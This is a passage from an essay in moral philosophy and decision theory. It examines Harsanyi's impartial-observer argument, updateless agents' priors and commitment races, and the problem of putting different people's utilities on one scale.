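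Broome also finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's causal one. If Ada took on all of Ben's characteristics, she would keep nothing of her own personality. Ben's life would then have to be exactly as good for her as it is for Ben, and the same goes for anyone else who imagines living it. If people prefer what would be better for them, everyone should therefore rank such lives in the same order. Broome accepts everything except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. One could defend it by saying that a life is better for someone *because* they prefer it, but Ada's preference can hardly make Ben's life better for Ben. One could also say that rational and well-informed people prefer what is better for them, but Broome sees nothing irrational or ill-informed in either his own ranking or the financial adviser's. He doubts that there is a fact about which of their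 lives is better, since lives contain different kinds of goods and people can reasonably weigh them differently.

Someone who thinks that only one thing makes a life good, such as pleasure, can resist this last step and compare lives by how much of it they contain. Mongin thinks that an objective account of well-being is the most promising way to get observers to agree, but their agreement would then rest on a philosophical argument about well-being instead of the theorem about preferences.

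### Many impartial observers

Without uniform extended preferences, we have Mongin's "Many Impartial Observers", each with a separate average. The Banker and the Shoemaker from La Fontaine's fable can illustrate how far apart those averages may be. In the fable, the poor Shoemaker's singing keeps the rich Banker awake. Suppose the town is considering a ban on singing before breakfast, which the Banker wants and the Shoemaker opposes. The numbers below are invented, but they fit Mongin's version of the story.

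| | Banker's extended utilities: ban / no ban | Shoemaker's extended utilities: ban / no ban |
|---|---|---|
| Living as the Banker | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.9 / 0.5 |
| Living as the Shoemaker | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.2 / 0.4 |
| Average | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.45 |

Both men agree that the ban is good for the Banker and bad for the Shoemaker. When each gives himself an even chance of being either man, the Banker opposes the ban and the Shoemaker supports it. Both have been perfectly impartial by Harsanyi's standard, and each has switched sides.

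The verdicts differ because the two men disagree about how much the ban matters to one of them compared with the other. Envy alone would not have this effect. If the Shoemaker merely thought better of the Banker's life as a whole, adding the same amount to both of his numbers for living as the Banker would raise both of his averages equally and leave his verdict unchanged. The examples of the academic and the Banker are about which life is better overall, so they don't directly show disagreement about how much a gain matters. But if people's values can affect how they rank whole lives, they probably sometimes affect how people compare gains within those lives too.

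There is a further difficulty once observers judge by their own values. Why should Ada, when she imagines being Ben, rank his options as Ben does? The principle of acceptance requires it, and Greaves and Lederman show what can go wrong without it for someone who wants to build a single ranking of people's welfare out of extended preferences. Suppose Ada and Ben each prefer situation $w$ to situation $z$ for themselves. Suppose also that everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ada in $z$ than Ben in $w$, and would rather be Ben in $z$ than Ada in $w$. If the welfare ranking follows people's preferences about their own lives, and also follows any preference that everyone shares, then

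$$(w,\text{Ada}) \succ (z,\text{Ada}) \succ (w,\text{Ben}) \succ (z,\text{Ben}) \succ (w,\text{Ada}),$$

where $\succ$ means "is better than". The ranking goes round in a circle. Acceptance rules this case out, because Ada's preferences here imply that she would rather be Ben in $z$ than Ben in $w$, which is the opposite of what Ben wants. Greaves and Lederman therefore argue that the project needs acceptance as a condition on rational preferences. It is an extra demand, though, and Ada could be consistent in all her choices without meeting it.

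Prasanta Pattanaik had also concluded that different observers would reach different averages, and in 1968 he suggested combining their moral rankings by applying Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to them. Mongin is unconvinced because the theorem relies on the Pareto condition, and he sees philosophical reasons to doubt that unanimity should settle moral questions as it might settle questions of interest. The method also fails if observers assign different probabilities to being each person. And since the theorem leaves its weights open, we would have to decide how much each observer's morality should count.

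### The updateless agent's own utility function

An updateless agent usually ranks the options by its own preferences. McAllister's formula uses one utility function to score every way the worlds might unfold. The agent's veil is therefore thin. The agent chooses as if it did not know which branch of its prior it was in, but it wants the same things in every branch.

An updateless Ada shares her water when both farmers want grain. If Ben wants trout instead, she votes for ditches all season, because trout are worth nothing to her in any branch. Not knowing which plot is hers gives her no reason to consider Ben in this case, though she may have other reasons, such as a belief that their choices are correlated.

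A LessWrong commenter made a similar observation about functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory does not treat itself as special when deciding, because it regards its decision as the output of reasoning that may be happening in many places at once. It remains special to itself in its utilities, because it still judges the results in all those places by its own values.

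Ben's trout would therefore enter Ada's calculation only if we supposed that she does not know her values. This could mean that her values are fixed and she is unsure what they are, that she is judging from an earlier time when she had different preferences, or that she does not have any preferences yet. These three interpretations lead to quite different results.

#### Unsure what one's values are

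If Ada's values are fixed but unknown to her, the standard theory applies unchanged. *Geometric UDT* gives an example in which people are about to switch on a superintelligent machine that should serve human values. They know that humans value either puppies or rainbows, and they give each possibility a probability of one half. If humans value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth 0. If humans value puppies, puppies are worth 90 and rainbows 0. The machine will be able to tell which is true within three seconds.

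We can put both possibilities into one utility function, which first checks what humans value and then counts puppies or rainbows accordingly. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 50 and always making puppies 45. Finding out first and then making the right thing is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 90 = 95,$$

so an updateless machine learns what people want and acts on it.

The result changes if people's values extend to what happens in the other possible world. Someone who values puppies this way would want there to be puppies even in a world where humans valued rainbows. The post calls such values "nosy neighbors". People can have them, though they sound odd, because a person can care about what happens in a simulation of another world, or even in an abstract mathematical structure. If rainbows in each world count fully when humans really value rainbows, and likewise for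 puppies, then always making rainbows is worth $0.5 \times (100+100) = 100$. Always making puppies is worth 90, and matching the world is still worth 95. The machine therefore makes rainbows even after it has learned that humans want puppies.

One commenter thought this was the right answer, since rainbows take fewer resources to make and nobody in the example minds which world they are in. Abram Demski, who wrote the post, replied that it depends on what the even odds represent. If people's values really are half puppies and half rainbows, the machine should make rainbows. But if people have true values and merely don't know them, the machine may do something terrible by those values when it could easily have avoided it. Demski proposes bargaining between the possible values, so that the machine can't ignore any of them completely.

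None of this gives Ada a reason to care about Ben for his own sake. Trout matter in her calculation only to the extent that she might discover that *she* values them. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance of that, trout get 1 percent of the weight, apart from any difference in scale, however many Bens there are downstream.

#### Judging from earlier preferences

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has suggested a more radical change. He considered a version of the theory in which an agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly looks for the best policy by the expectations it had then, and applies that policy to its present situation. The earlier agent has less information than the later one, but it uses the later one's utility function. Ngo found this suspicious. If an agent goes back so far that it does not know who or where it is, it is hard to see how it could know what it cares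 about.

Ngo first thought of letting the earlier agent choose a policy that would take its later utility function into account, whatever it turned out to be. But the earlier agent would then need to weigh different utility functions against one another, and there is no standard way to do that. He concluded that the agent must go back to its earlier preferences too, including those about how its values should develop. He said this brings updateless decision theory "closer to an ethical theory".

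This supplies someone to rank the options. Suppose that at ten Ada had no strong views about grain or trout and wanted to have whatever she would enjoy as an adult. The ten-year-old can weigh a future in which she wants grain against one in which she wants trout, and she might well choose ditches until midsummer in both. But if she was devoted to grain at ten and hoped to stay that way, going back will not help the case for trout at all. The answer depends on how far back she goes and what she wanted then.

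It also depends on whose childhood preferences are used. Ben could start from his own and reach a different compromise, just as the Banker and the Shoemaker reached different averages. Ada may also be able to redescribe her childhood preferences as her real values, and her later ones as evidence about how to satisfy them. She would then be back to having fixed values and being uncertain what they imply. Whether the adult Ada has any reason to follow her childhood preferences is a separate problem.

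#### Having no preferences yet

Ngo has also speculated, with the warning that the idea might be crazy, about an agent that goes back until it is uncertain which agent it is. If it loses all its preferences in doing so, it has no basis for ranking the options. Voorhoeve's amnesiac could choose what she would rather learn, but only because the veil had not removed all her preferences, as Greaves and Lederman note.

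A chooser without preferences would have no reason to pick one rule for the stream over another, even if they could predict exactly how satisfied Ada and Ben would be under each. If we told this chooser to maximise average satisfaction, we would be adding an instruction that Harsanyi hoped to derive from the chooser's own preferences. Armstrong's disembodied souls do not have this problem, because each already has a utility function, though they still have to settle their weights.

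## Assigning the chance of being each party

Even if the chooser can compare being Ada with 5 tonnes of grain and being Ben with 30 trout, the chooser still needs a chance of being each. When the farmers drew lots for their plots, the draw determined those chances. Nobody draws lots for a taste for grain or trout, so the even chance in the trout example was only an assumption.

### From impartiality to equal chances

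Harsanyi reasoned from impartiality to ignorance of one's position, and from that ignorance to an equal chance of occupying each position. Mongin notes that Harsanyi offered no further defence of the equal-chance assumption.

One can argue that impartiality doesn't require ignorance. A judge whose neighbour is suing a stranger can be impartial while knowing which of them is her neighbour. She can set that fact aside without assigning a probability to being either party. Harsanyi replaced setting a fact aside with not knowing it, which turned a moral question into one that decision theory could handle.

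The step from ignorance to equal chances is easier to attack. It relies on Laplace's *principle of insufficient reason*, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one likelier than another. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists this as one of four standard criteria for choosing when no probabilities are available. The other three, named after Wald, Savage and Hurwicz, don't use probabilities. Rawls, who wanted no probabilities behind the veil, objected that nothing known about a society supports an equal chance of being anyone in it. If Ada knows the draw is fair, she has a reason to expect each plot half the time, which she would lack if she knew nothing about the draw.

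Equal chances also have a moral defence. Lara Buchak, who has her own version of the veil argument, agrees with Harsanyi that the choosers need equal chances if their choice is to represent treating everyone equally. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the choice between equal chances and no probabilities is a moral one, which decision theory cannot settle. On this view, Harsanyi's equal chances express an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal of probabilities protects the separateness of persons.

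This defence makes the assumption more plausible but weakens the argument. Mongin objects that if we assume equal chances because everyone should count equally, we have already assumed the equal weights. The theorem then can't also be a reason to accept them.

### What counts as one party

Laplace's principle gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. Suppose a society has 10 landowners and 90 labourers and must choose between two tax rules. The second and third columns show utilities on a common scale.

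| Rule | Each landowner | Each labourer | Average with an equal chance per person | Average with an equal chance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low tax | 100 | 20 | 28 | 60 |
| High tax | 40 | 30 | 31 | 35 |

A chooser who is equally likely to be any of the hundred people prefers the high tax, while one who is equally likely to belong to either class prefers the low tax. Both are ignorant of their position, so ignorance alone doesn't determine whether to assign equal chances to people or to classes. A good reason to assign them to people is that people matter morally and classes don't, but that is again a moral reason.

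Harsanyi assigned the chances by counting people, though he did not always describe them in the same way. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, quotes a 1982 passage in which the chooser has a $1/n$ chance of occupying each social position, ranked from highest to lowest. In a 1992 passage, the chooser has an equal chance of ending up in each individual's position, with that individual's utility function. Weithman doubts that the two descriptions are equivalent.

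Counting people also requires knowing how many are in each position. In the table, the numbers were 10 and 90 under both rules, but a high tax might turn some landowners into labourers. Weithman raises this problem against Buchak, whose choosers compare basic principles for a whole society and so must know how many people would end up in each class under every principle. He finds it implausible that anyone could know this for some of the principles. Buchak has asked critics to suppose, for the sake of argument, that the information is available, and she argues that having it would not make the choosers partial. Weithman replies that a choice of fundamental principles of justice should reflect more demanding moral ideals than impartiality, and that these ideals rule out giving the choosers this information. His objection is limited to that choice, so it would not stop Ada and Ben from counting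 the farmers on their stream.

### Inferring the chances from preferences

Mongin considers an ignorant observer who uses probabilities but need not make them equal. This fits a common view among Bayesians, who represent uncertainty by probabilities. Many of them think rationality requires only that a prior be consistent, so two people with no evidence may start from different priors.

In this version, a social state $f$ gives each person a lottery over outcomes of their own, and observer $i$ morally prefers the state with the highest value of

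$$w_i(f)=\sum_{j}p_i(j)\,u_{ij}(f).$$

Here $p_i(j)$ is the probability that observer $i$ assigns to being person $j$, and $u_{ij}(f)$ is the expected utility that $i$ assigns to $j$'s lottery. The formula resembles Harsanyi's average, with $p_i(j)$ in place of $1/n$.

Mongin infers the observer's probabilities from two rankings. The first, the observer's extended preferences, covers lotteries with stated chances of being each person. The second covers social states with no stated chances, so the observer has to supply them. The theorem assumes that both rankings satisfy the vNM conditions and that they agree whenever only one person's outcomes are at stake. It also assumes that if two states differ only for $j$, the observer ranks them as $j$ does.

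The fruit example shows how this works. On the observer's scale, the gap between a coconut and a banana was 0.8 as Ann and 0.4 as Bob. Suppose that, when no chances are stated, the observer thinks it just as good to replace Bob's coconut with a banana as to replace Ann's. Then

$$0.8\,p(\text{Ann})=0.4\,p(\text{Bob}),$$

and since the two probabilities add up to 1, the observer is acting on a one-third chance of being Ann and a two-thirds chance of being Bob.

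This removes an arbitrary element from Harsanyi's theorem, where the weights were equal only on the observer's scale. In Mongin's version, doubling Ann's numbers alone would misstate how the observer ranks lotteries between being Ann and being Bob. We can still multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor without affecting the probabilities.

However, the probabilities will usually be unequal, and they can differ between observers even if everyone has the same extended preferences. The premises also allow extreme values. An observer in the landowners' society could put a probability of 0.99 on being a landowner and divide the rest among the 90 labourers. Few people would call that observer impartial. Mongin admits that the unequal weights may be hard to accept, but replies that at least we now have an argument for them. Edi Karni's 1998 construction recovers equal weights by adding an axiom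 that the observer gives every individual the same probability. That axiom, too, needs a justification other than the observer's ignorance.

Mongin also sketches a version that uses objective frequencies. Harsanyi assumes that the observer knows the laws of psychology, so perhaps the observer also knows how common the causes of each person's preferences are. If Ann's tastes come from a common kind of upbringing and Bob's from a rare one, Ann could get more weight. With uniform extended preferences, all observers would then agree on the weights, but they would still generally be unequal.

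### Probability times scale

Garrabrant (2022) points out in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* that a utilitarian's weights combine two quantities that are easy to mistake for one, the chooser's chance of being each person and the size of the unit used to measure that person's utility. The calculation multiplies the two, so only their product affects the result.

Suppose the chooser has a 0.8 chance of being Ada and a 0.2 chance of being Ben, but one unit on Ben's scale counts for four on Ada's. Their weights are

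$$0.8\times1=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.2\times4=0.8.$$

The chooser will pick the same policy as someone with equal chances and equal units, because every total is 1.6 times as large. We therefore can't tell from the chosen policy whether the chooser thought they were unlikely to be Ben but that he had a lot at stake, or thought the two farmers were equal in both respects. Mongin could separate the probability from the scale only because his observers had a second ranking, over lotteries with stated chances, and an agent without extended preferences has no comparable ranking.

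The difference still matters when circumstances change. If ten more trout fishers move in downstream, that is a reason to raise the chance of being someone who wants trout, but not to change how much a trout is worth to Ben.

Garrabrant thinks we have more to go on with the probabilities than with the scales. He treats the probabilities as closer to an empirical question about how likely it was beforehand that one would observe the world as a given person. But he does not think the distribution should be uniform, because there are many people one could be and, he writes, "they exist to different extents", especially when they may or may not be born in the future.

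Charlie Steiner, commenting on Garrabrant's post, doubts that any neutral standpoint is available. Humans are physical systems, and we work out what one of them wants by fitting a model to it. Which model fits best depends partly on the programming language we use to measure how simple each model is. Steiner thinks that in practice people imagine the veil using whatever modelling assumptions come naturally to them. An agent might even exploit this by adopting assumptions that only it would endorse, and so use knowledge of its identity that the veil is meant to hide.

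### Nine hundred agents against one hundred

The choice of what to count has large effects when many agents share the same values. Suppose a world contains 1,000 agents, of whom 900 hold values A and 100 hold values B. The B-holders control 70 percent of the resources. An agent must decide which group to help in each of two projects. The first would give either 2 units of utility to each A-holder or 1 unit to each B-holder. The second would give either 1 unit to each A-holder or 2 units to each B-holder. Suppose also that the utilities are already on a common scale.

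| What gets an equal chance | Chance of A : chance of B | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 9 : 1 | Help A (18 against 1) | Help A (9 against 2) |
| Each value system | 1 : 1 | Help A (2 against 1) | Help B (1 against 2) |
| Each unit of resources | 3 : 7 | Help B (6 against 7) | Help B (3 against 14) |

Assigning chances by counting agents is closest to Harsanyi's approach. It lets a group gain influence by adding members, which seems right if each new member is another person whose life can go well or badly, but less clearly right if the new members are a thousand copies of one program.

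Counting value systems avoids this problem, but the result depends on where one value system ends and another begins. If 450 of the A-holders care slightly more about wheat and the other 450 about barley, we might count three value systems and cut B's share from a half to a third, although nobody's preferences have changed. *Geometric UDT*, which proposed bargaining between possible human values, faces a similar problem. It suggests weighting each hypothesis in the bargain by its probability so that the result depends less on how we divide up the possibilities, but this requires that we already have the probabilities.

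Counting resources looks more like a bargaining rule than a way to describe ignorance. The B-holders' wealth gives them more to offer and more to withhold, but it is hard to see why it should make a chooser more likely to be one of them. Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related point in a comment on Garrabrant's post. In his example, 99.99 percent of all agents want paperclips and feel nothing. If every agent has equal bargaining power, the others may have a reason to make paperclips. If the paperclip-makers are all locked in a box, the others have no such reason under many value systems, although the headcount is the same. DiGiovanni adds that he would care about the agents in the box if the lack of paperclips made them really sad, so even the headcount matters to him only when someone's welfare is at stake.

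#### What an updateless prior supports

An updateless agent's prior does not determine which of these ratios to use. McAllister's formula assigns probabilities to ways the worlds might unfold. All 1,000 agents live in the same world, so the agent can be certain how that world unfolds without having a probability for being an A-holder or a B-holder. Getting 9:1 requires adding Harsanyi's assumption that the agent is equally likely to be anyone in the world.

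A prior over what the agent's own values might be could give A and B a 1:1 ratio, but it need not. If the agent thinks simpler values are more probable, for instance, the ratio will depend on how long it takes to describe A and B. The B-holders' wealth affects the updateless calculation because a policy of helping others achieves more when a rich agent follows it, but that wealth does not make anyone more likely to be a B-holder.

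It is also unclear whether an updateless agent's probabilities describe only what is likely. In the discussion under *Geometric UDT*, one reply says that they feel more like a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about what happens in each branch. If so, calling B's share a probability does not explain why B should get that share. An agent that gives B-holders a tenth of its prior may just be giving them a tenth of its total concern.

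The post distinguishes an "honest prior" from a "fair prior". In its example of puppies and rainbows, the honest prior of even odds led the machine to make rainbows everywhere, even after it learned that people wanted puppies. The proposed bargain starts instead from the policy of finding out what people value and acting on it. No other policy in this example is better for both hypotheses, so the machine follows that one. We can then work backwards to a prior that makes this policy optimal. If the probability of rainbows is 9/19 instead of 1/2, making only rainbows, making only puppies and finding out first are all worth about 94.7. The change in probability cancels the difference in scale, since 9/19 of 100 equals 10/19 of 90.

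The fair prior therefore comes from the compromise. It can't serve as independent evidence that the compromise has the right weights.

### When the number of parties is uncertain

The cases so far have assumed that everyone will exist whichever policy is chosen. When a policy affects who is born, average and total utility can rank the options differently. Suppose one plan leads to 100 people with a utility of 10 each, and another leads to 200 people with a utility of 6 each. The first plan has the higher average utility, but the second has the higher total, 1,200 against 1,000.

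Which total or average the chooser maximises depends on whether the veil hides the chooser's existence. A chooser who is certain to be one of the valley's inhabitants expects 10 under the first plan and 6 under the second. Now suppose that there are 1,000 possible people, that the chooser is equally likely to be any of them, and that never existing has a utility of 0. The two plans are then worth

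$$\frac{100}{1000}\times10=1.0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{200}{1000}\times6=1.2,$$

so the chooser prefers the larger population. The size of the pool doesn't matter as long as it is the same for both plans.

The zero point now affects the ranking, although it dropped out of every earlier comparison. If never existing is worth 4 on the same scale, the plans are worth 4.6 and 4.4, and the chooser prefers the smaller population again. A chooser behind this veil has to compare living with never existing, and cannot use the principle of acceptance to do so because there is no one whose preferences about non-existence the chooser could adopt.

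Uncertainty about numbers can have the same effect even when the policy does not change who exists. Return to the A-holders and B-holders, and suppose a fair coin has determined whether there are 100 B-holders or 2,700. There are 900 A-holders either way. A chooser who is sure to exist takes each world in turn and has a chance of

$$0.5\times\frac{100}{1000}+0.5\times\frac{2700}{3600}=0.425$$

of holding values B. If we instead count every possible agent by its probability of existing, we expect 900 A-holders and 1,400 B-holders, and B's share rises to about 0.61. So if the agent can give every A-holder 1 unit or every B-holder 1 unit, it helps A by the first method and B by the second.

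*Acausal trade* discusses an agreement that goes further, based on a universal prior over the values possible agents might have. Agents who followed it would not update on the fact that they exist. They would give some weight to values that no one actually holds, because an agent with those values could have existed. Armstrong rejects such an agreement for agents that already exist, partly because they have nothing to gain from it.

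### Choosing a prior that others can find

The AI researcher Richard Ngo came to the same problem by asking how a group of idealised agents could merge into one. He considered five proposals in turn, each meant to fix the previous one.

The simplest option is for the merged agent to maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with weights set by bargaining. This can leave everyone worse off than necessary if the members have different beliefs. Suppose the members are two farmers, and Ada expects a wet year while Ben expects a dry one. Both would be glad to give Ada more of the harvest in wet years and Ben more in dry ones, but fixed weights favour the same farmer whatever the weather. Ngo therefore lets the weights change over time, depending on how accurately each member predicted the future.

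The agents would still miss some gains from cooperating with agents elsewhere. An agent that wants paperclips might live in a universe where staples are easy to make and paperclips are hard to make. It would like to make staples for an agent in a universe where the reverse is true, if that agent made paperclips in return. Ngo's third proposal allows for this trade by having each member keep the commitments that earlier versions of itself would have made.

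That creates an incentive to commit early. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. Agents who can commit in advance may likewise rush to be the first to insist on a good deal, which decision theorists call a *commitment race*.

In the fourth proposal, Ngo adds a thick veil, under which the members also keep commitments that they would have made before they knew who they were or what they valued. He argues that behind this veil they would not have wanted destructive races, since they might have been on either side. But if we remove all of an agent's values, beliefs and circumstances, everything depends on its prior. Ngo then asks how an agent that does not know who it is or what it values could know its prior.

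His fifth proposal is to choose the prior for its usefulness. Commitments made behind the veil help only if other agents find them credible. So the agents should use a prior that is obviously not chosen to favour anyone and that many kinds of agents can easily reason about. Such a prior is a *Schelling point*, an option that people can converge on without communicating because they expect one another to notice it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a town might both go to the main square.

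One reader could not see how this answers the question of where the prior comes from. It replaces the search for a correct prior with a search for the one that would bring about the most cooperation. But to judge that, an agent needs some idea of which other agents exist and how they think, which already requires a prior. Ngo also concedes that finding the prior that best promotes cooperation would take an impossible amount of computation.

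A comment under *In defense of open-minded UDT* suggests instead that an updateless agent could revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on the principles for setting priors. Reflection might lead to an objective prior, if there is one. Such a prior would answer Ngo's question without being a matter of convention, but nobody in the exchange says what it would be.

#### Whether the veil stops the race

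A critic of Ngo's list objected to the idea that a veil would prevent commitment races, because there may be several equally natural priors. Suppose most minds would recognise five of them, and the third is slightly better for one agent than the others are. That agent can commit early to accepting only the third prior and hope the rest give in. The race then restarts over which veil to use. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes the same point about updateless agents in general, who may choose very different policies and fail to coordinate if their priors differ. Its author has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on priors that avoid this.

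Ngo's proposal reduces the disagreement, since five obvious priors are easier to deal with than a separate one for every agent. The critic agrees that agents are somewhat less likely to fight over the five. Whether they would avoid a fight altogether depends on which agents there are and what they expect of one another.

The other objection is that a chooser behind the veil might approve of aggressive commitments. Suppose the chooser has a 1 percent chance of being a powerful agent that would gain 1,000 units by making threats, and a 99 percent chance of being a weak one that would lose 5. Allowing the threats is worth

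$$0.01\times1000-0.99\times5=5.05$$

units on average, so the chooser allows them.

Ngo replied that this is not a failure, because allowing the threats seems to be the best outcome if the gains to the powerful agents really outweigh the losses to the weak ones. The critic answered with an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips, while the critic's own utility grows at most in proportion to the number of happy people. The critic does not accept that all the resources should therefore go into paperclips. Ngo assumes that the powerful agent gains 1,000 units. If we score that gain at 400 instead, the threats are worth −0.95 units and the same chooser forbids them.

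## Putting the parties' utilities on one scale

The chooser allowed the threats when the powerful agent's gain counted as 1,000 units and forbade them when it counted as 400. The veil does not tell the chooser which figure to use. Oesterheld has a simpler example of the same difficulty, in which people with different tastes share cakes. One of them, whom we can call Clara, likes strawberry cake four times as much as vanilla. Another, Dan, likes the two equally. Their utilities rise in proportion to how much cake they eat, so we can write

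$$u_{\text{Clara}} = 4s + v \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_{\text{Dan}} = s + v,$$

where $s$ and $v$ are the amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake that each person gets.

Suppose there is one strawberry cake to give away, and the chooser has an even chance of being Clara or Dan. Giving it to Clara is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and giving it to Dan is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Clara gets the cake. If we multiply Dan's numbers by 8, his utility function becomes $8s + 8v$. This describes the same tastes, because he still likes the flavours equally and would accept the same gambles. But giving him the cake is now worth 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the chooser gives it to Dan instead.

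If we multiply Dan's numbers by some other factor $k$, he gets any vanilla cake once $k$ is above 1 and any strawberry cake once $k$ is above 4. So the preferences imply that if only one of the two flavours goes to Clara, it should be strawberry, but they don't determine how much cake she should get overall. Equal probabilities don't determine this either, because a person's weight is their probability times their scale.

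### Where a rate of exchange could come from

The chooser could set the scale as Harsanyi's observer does, by consulting their own preferences about being Clara with the cake and being Dan with it. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that this turns all comparisons between people into comparisons within the observer's own preferences. The rates of exchange between Clara's and Dan's utilities are therefore an input to the argument. The veil doesn't change these rates, because it multiplies both people's utilities by one half.

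Harsanyi thought that psychology could supply the rates. If two observers disagreed about whether Clara or Dan would gain more from a cake, their disagreement would then be about a fact. We make such comparisons all the time. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls it a platitude that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and that some people get more out of great art than others.

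These platitudes show that we know something about how people's utilities compare, but they are too rough to fix a number. Most people would agree that a starving person gains more from a cake than someone who has just had lunch. They would find it harder to say whether Dan's enjoyment counts for three or five times as much as the original scale shows, and who gets the strawberry cake depends on which figure is used. Mongin also objects that observers could agree on every psychological prediction and still have different extended preferences.

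Harsanyi proposed giving everyone's utility function equal weight once they were all "expressed in equal utility units". Oesterheld replies that this only moves the problem to the choice of scale. Someone who weights everyone equally must still explain why Dan's utility function is $s + v$ and not $8s + 8v$.

The problem of comparing utilities also arises for a single person whose values change. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) gives the example of Aneri, who must choose between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation suits her current values, since she wants some freedom in her work. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation suits her now. Calling it "slightly better" compares her present self's utility with her future self's, and the two selves'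 preferences don't determine that comparison, just as Clara's and Dan's don't. An updateless agent that chooses from the standpoint it had before its values settled has the same difficulty.

Oesterheld argues that it would be wasteful for each party to use the units that favour it. Suppose two agents in similar positions each count their own utility double. Each can give the other 15 units by giving up 10 of its own, and each refuses, because it counts the 10 as 20. If both had agreed, each would have been 5 units better off. Oesterheld admits that he has no general proof that biased weights are always wasteful, but the example gives agents whose choices are correlated a reason to look for units they can all use.

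### Utility and wellbeing

Even if everyone accepted the observer's rates, a sum of vNM utilities might not be a sum of wellbeing. Amartya Sen raised this objection in 1976, and John Weymark later made it precise. The vNM conditions concern only how a person ranks lotteries, so twice the gain in utility may not be twice the gain in wellbeing.

Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate the objection by supposing that everyone's wellbeing is the cube of their vNM utility. Take two people and two ways to divide something between them:

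| Division | vNM utilities | Total | Wellbeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 and 2 | 4 | 8 and 8 | 16 |
| Unequal | 3 and 0 | 3 | 27 and 0 | 27 |

Harsanyi's observer prefers the equal division, but a utilitarian who wanted to maximise wellbeing would choose the unequal one, which contains more wellbeing in total. The observer adds up the cube roots of people's wellbeing, so an extra unit of wellbeing counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, notes that philosophers often call this idea the *priority view*, and treats it as a way of modifying utilitarianism to give some value to equality. So even if the theorem is correct, it may not support standard utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing itself.

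Harsanyi did not see Sen's point. He thought that if Sen would use a person's vNM utility to represent their interests when evaluating policies, then refusing to call it a measure of their welfare was a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which a critic asks what welfare numbers could mean if they aren't vNM utilities. Sen's spokesman answers that the numbers reflect his own introspection, as the critic's numbers for comparing people presumably do too.

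#### Broome's and Greaves's answers

In a 2008 chapter, Broome called Sen's argument the "standard objection" and defended Harsanyi against it. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. If we don't, there is no independent measure of wellbeing that vNM utility could fail to match. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, notes that Weymark, Fleurbaey and Salles have questioned this defence, and that Broome himself finds other parts of Harsanyi's argument problematic.

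Greaves develops a similar answer at length. Suppose someone asks whether a cube-shaped package that is twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The question has no answer until we know whether "twice as big" refers to length, the area of each face or volume. Everyone may agree on which packages are bigger without having settled this. Greaves thinks "wellbeing" was in the same position before the 1940s. People could say which lives were better, but their use of the word did not fix a single scale for how much better. On her reading, Harsanyi chose one of the permissible scales and then proved something about it.

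To resist this, a critic needs another way to measure differences in wellbeing, and Greaves considers a few. If wellbeing is happiness, and there are only finitely many levels of happiness between any two, we could count the steps. Or we could use whatever physical quantity turns out to underlie happiness, such as the rate at which certain neurons fire. She objects that nothing ensures that such a scale would track what matters. There might be many steps between two states that seem almost equally good, and few between two that seem very different in value. The vNM scale does better because it comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking for which benefits.

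I find this persuasive against someone who simply insists that wellbeing must be something else, but less so against a hedonist with a definite account of how to measure pleasure. Greaves concedes that the critics would be right if "wellbeing" clearly referred to a scale like the hedonist's.

Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, also gives the critics some support. He considers utility functions that represent strength of preference, i.e. whether moving from $x$ to $y$ is a bigger improvement for someone than moving from $z$ to $w$. In 1999 Charles Harvey proved a theorem for such functions that resembles Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. Hosoya shows that if both theorems apply to the same society, and any combination of individual utility levels can occur, then strength of preference and vNM utility must coincide for everyone. In the table, for example,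 if strength of preference were the cube of vNM utility, society would have to rank the two divisions both by the sum of the utilities and by the sum of their cubes, and with equal weights these rankings disagree. Since nothing in the definitions makes the two kinds of utility coincide, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks.

#### When the aim is a compromise

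For agents who want a compromise between their preferences, most of this dispute doesn't matter. We can add a third option to the table, a coin toss that gives both people a vNM utility of 3 on heads and 0 on tails. Each expects 1.5 from the toss, so both prefer the equal division, which gives them 2 each. But the toss has an expected total wellbeing of 0.5 × (27 + 27) = 27, compared with 16 for the equal division, so someone who maximised total wellbeing would impose a gamble that both people reject. A benevolent planner might be able to defend this, but two agents negotiating for themselves would have no reason to agree to it. They should use vNM utilities because these represent which risky policies each agent would accept. This also works for agents that have no wellbeing, such as one that wants paperclips and feels nothing.

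Even if Clara's and Dan's vNM utilities are the right things to add, we still need a common unit for them before we can tell who should get the strawberry cake. Greaves distinguishes Sen's objection from the objection that Harsanyi has at most established a weighted sum with unknown weights, and she accepts the second one.

### Three ways to set the unit

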